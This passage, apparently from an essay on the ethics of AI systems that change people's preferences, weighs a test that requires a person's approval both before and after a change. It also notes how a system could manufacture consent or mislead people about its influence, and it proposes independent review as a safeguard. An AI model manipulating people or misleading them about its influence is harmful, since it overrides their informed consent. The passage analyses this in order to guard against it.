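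Another test is whether the person approves of the change both before and after it. Bob fails because he objects at the start, and Derek fails because he regrets the result. The guitar beginner passes. This test is less demanding than ParetoUD because it considers only the person's views before and after the change, not the views of versions of the person that never come to exist.

Asking for approval beforehand stops a system from manufacturing consent by changing the person first, and asking again afterwards reveals unpleasant consequences that the person didn't foresee. But requiring both approvals rules out some good changes. A patient may reject treatment because of the beliefs it would correct, and Charlie might refuse a chatbot that questioned thoughts he still endorsed. Allowing the chatbot to proceed anyway would require judging that those thoughts are bad for him, and that judgment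 can't be based on any record of his approval.

The test can also pass a bad change if the system misleads the person both before and after the influence. Beforehand, the person needs an accurate description of what the system will try to change. Afterwards, they need to know how it did so and what they might have had instead, which the explanation in the e-book experiment left out. A company that profits from the change is a poor choice to describe it or collect the person's approval. An independent reviewer could do both, and could ask again after the person has lived with the result for months.
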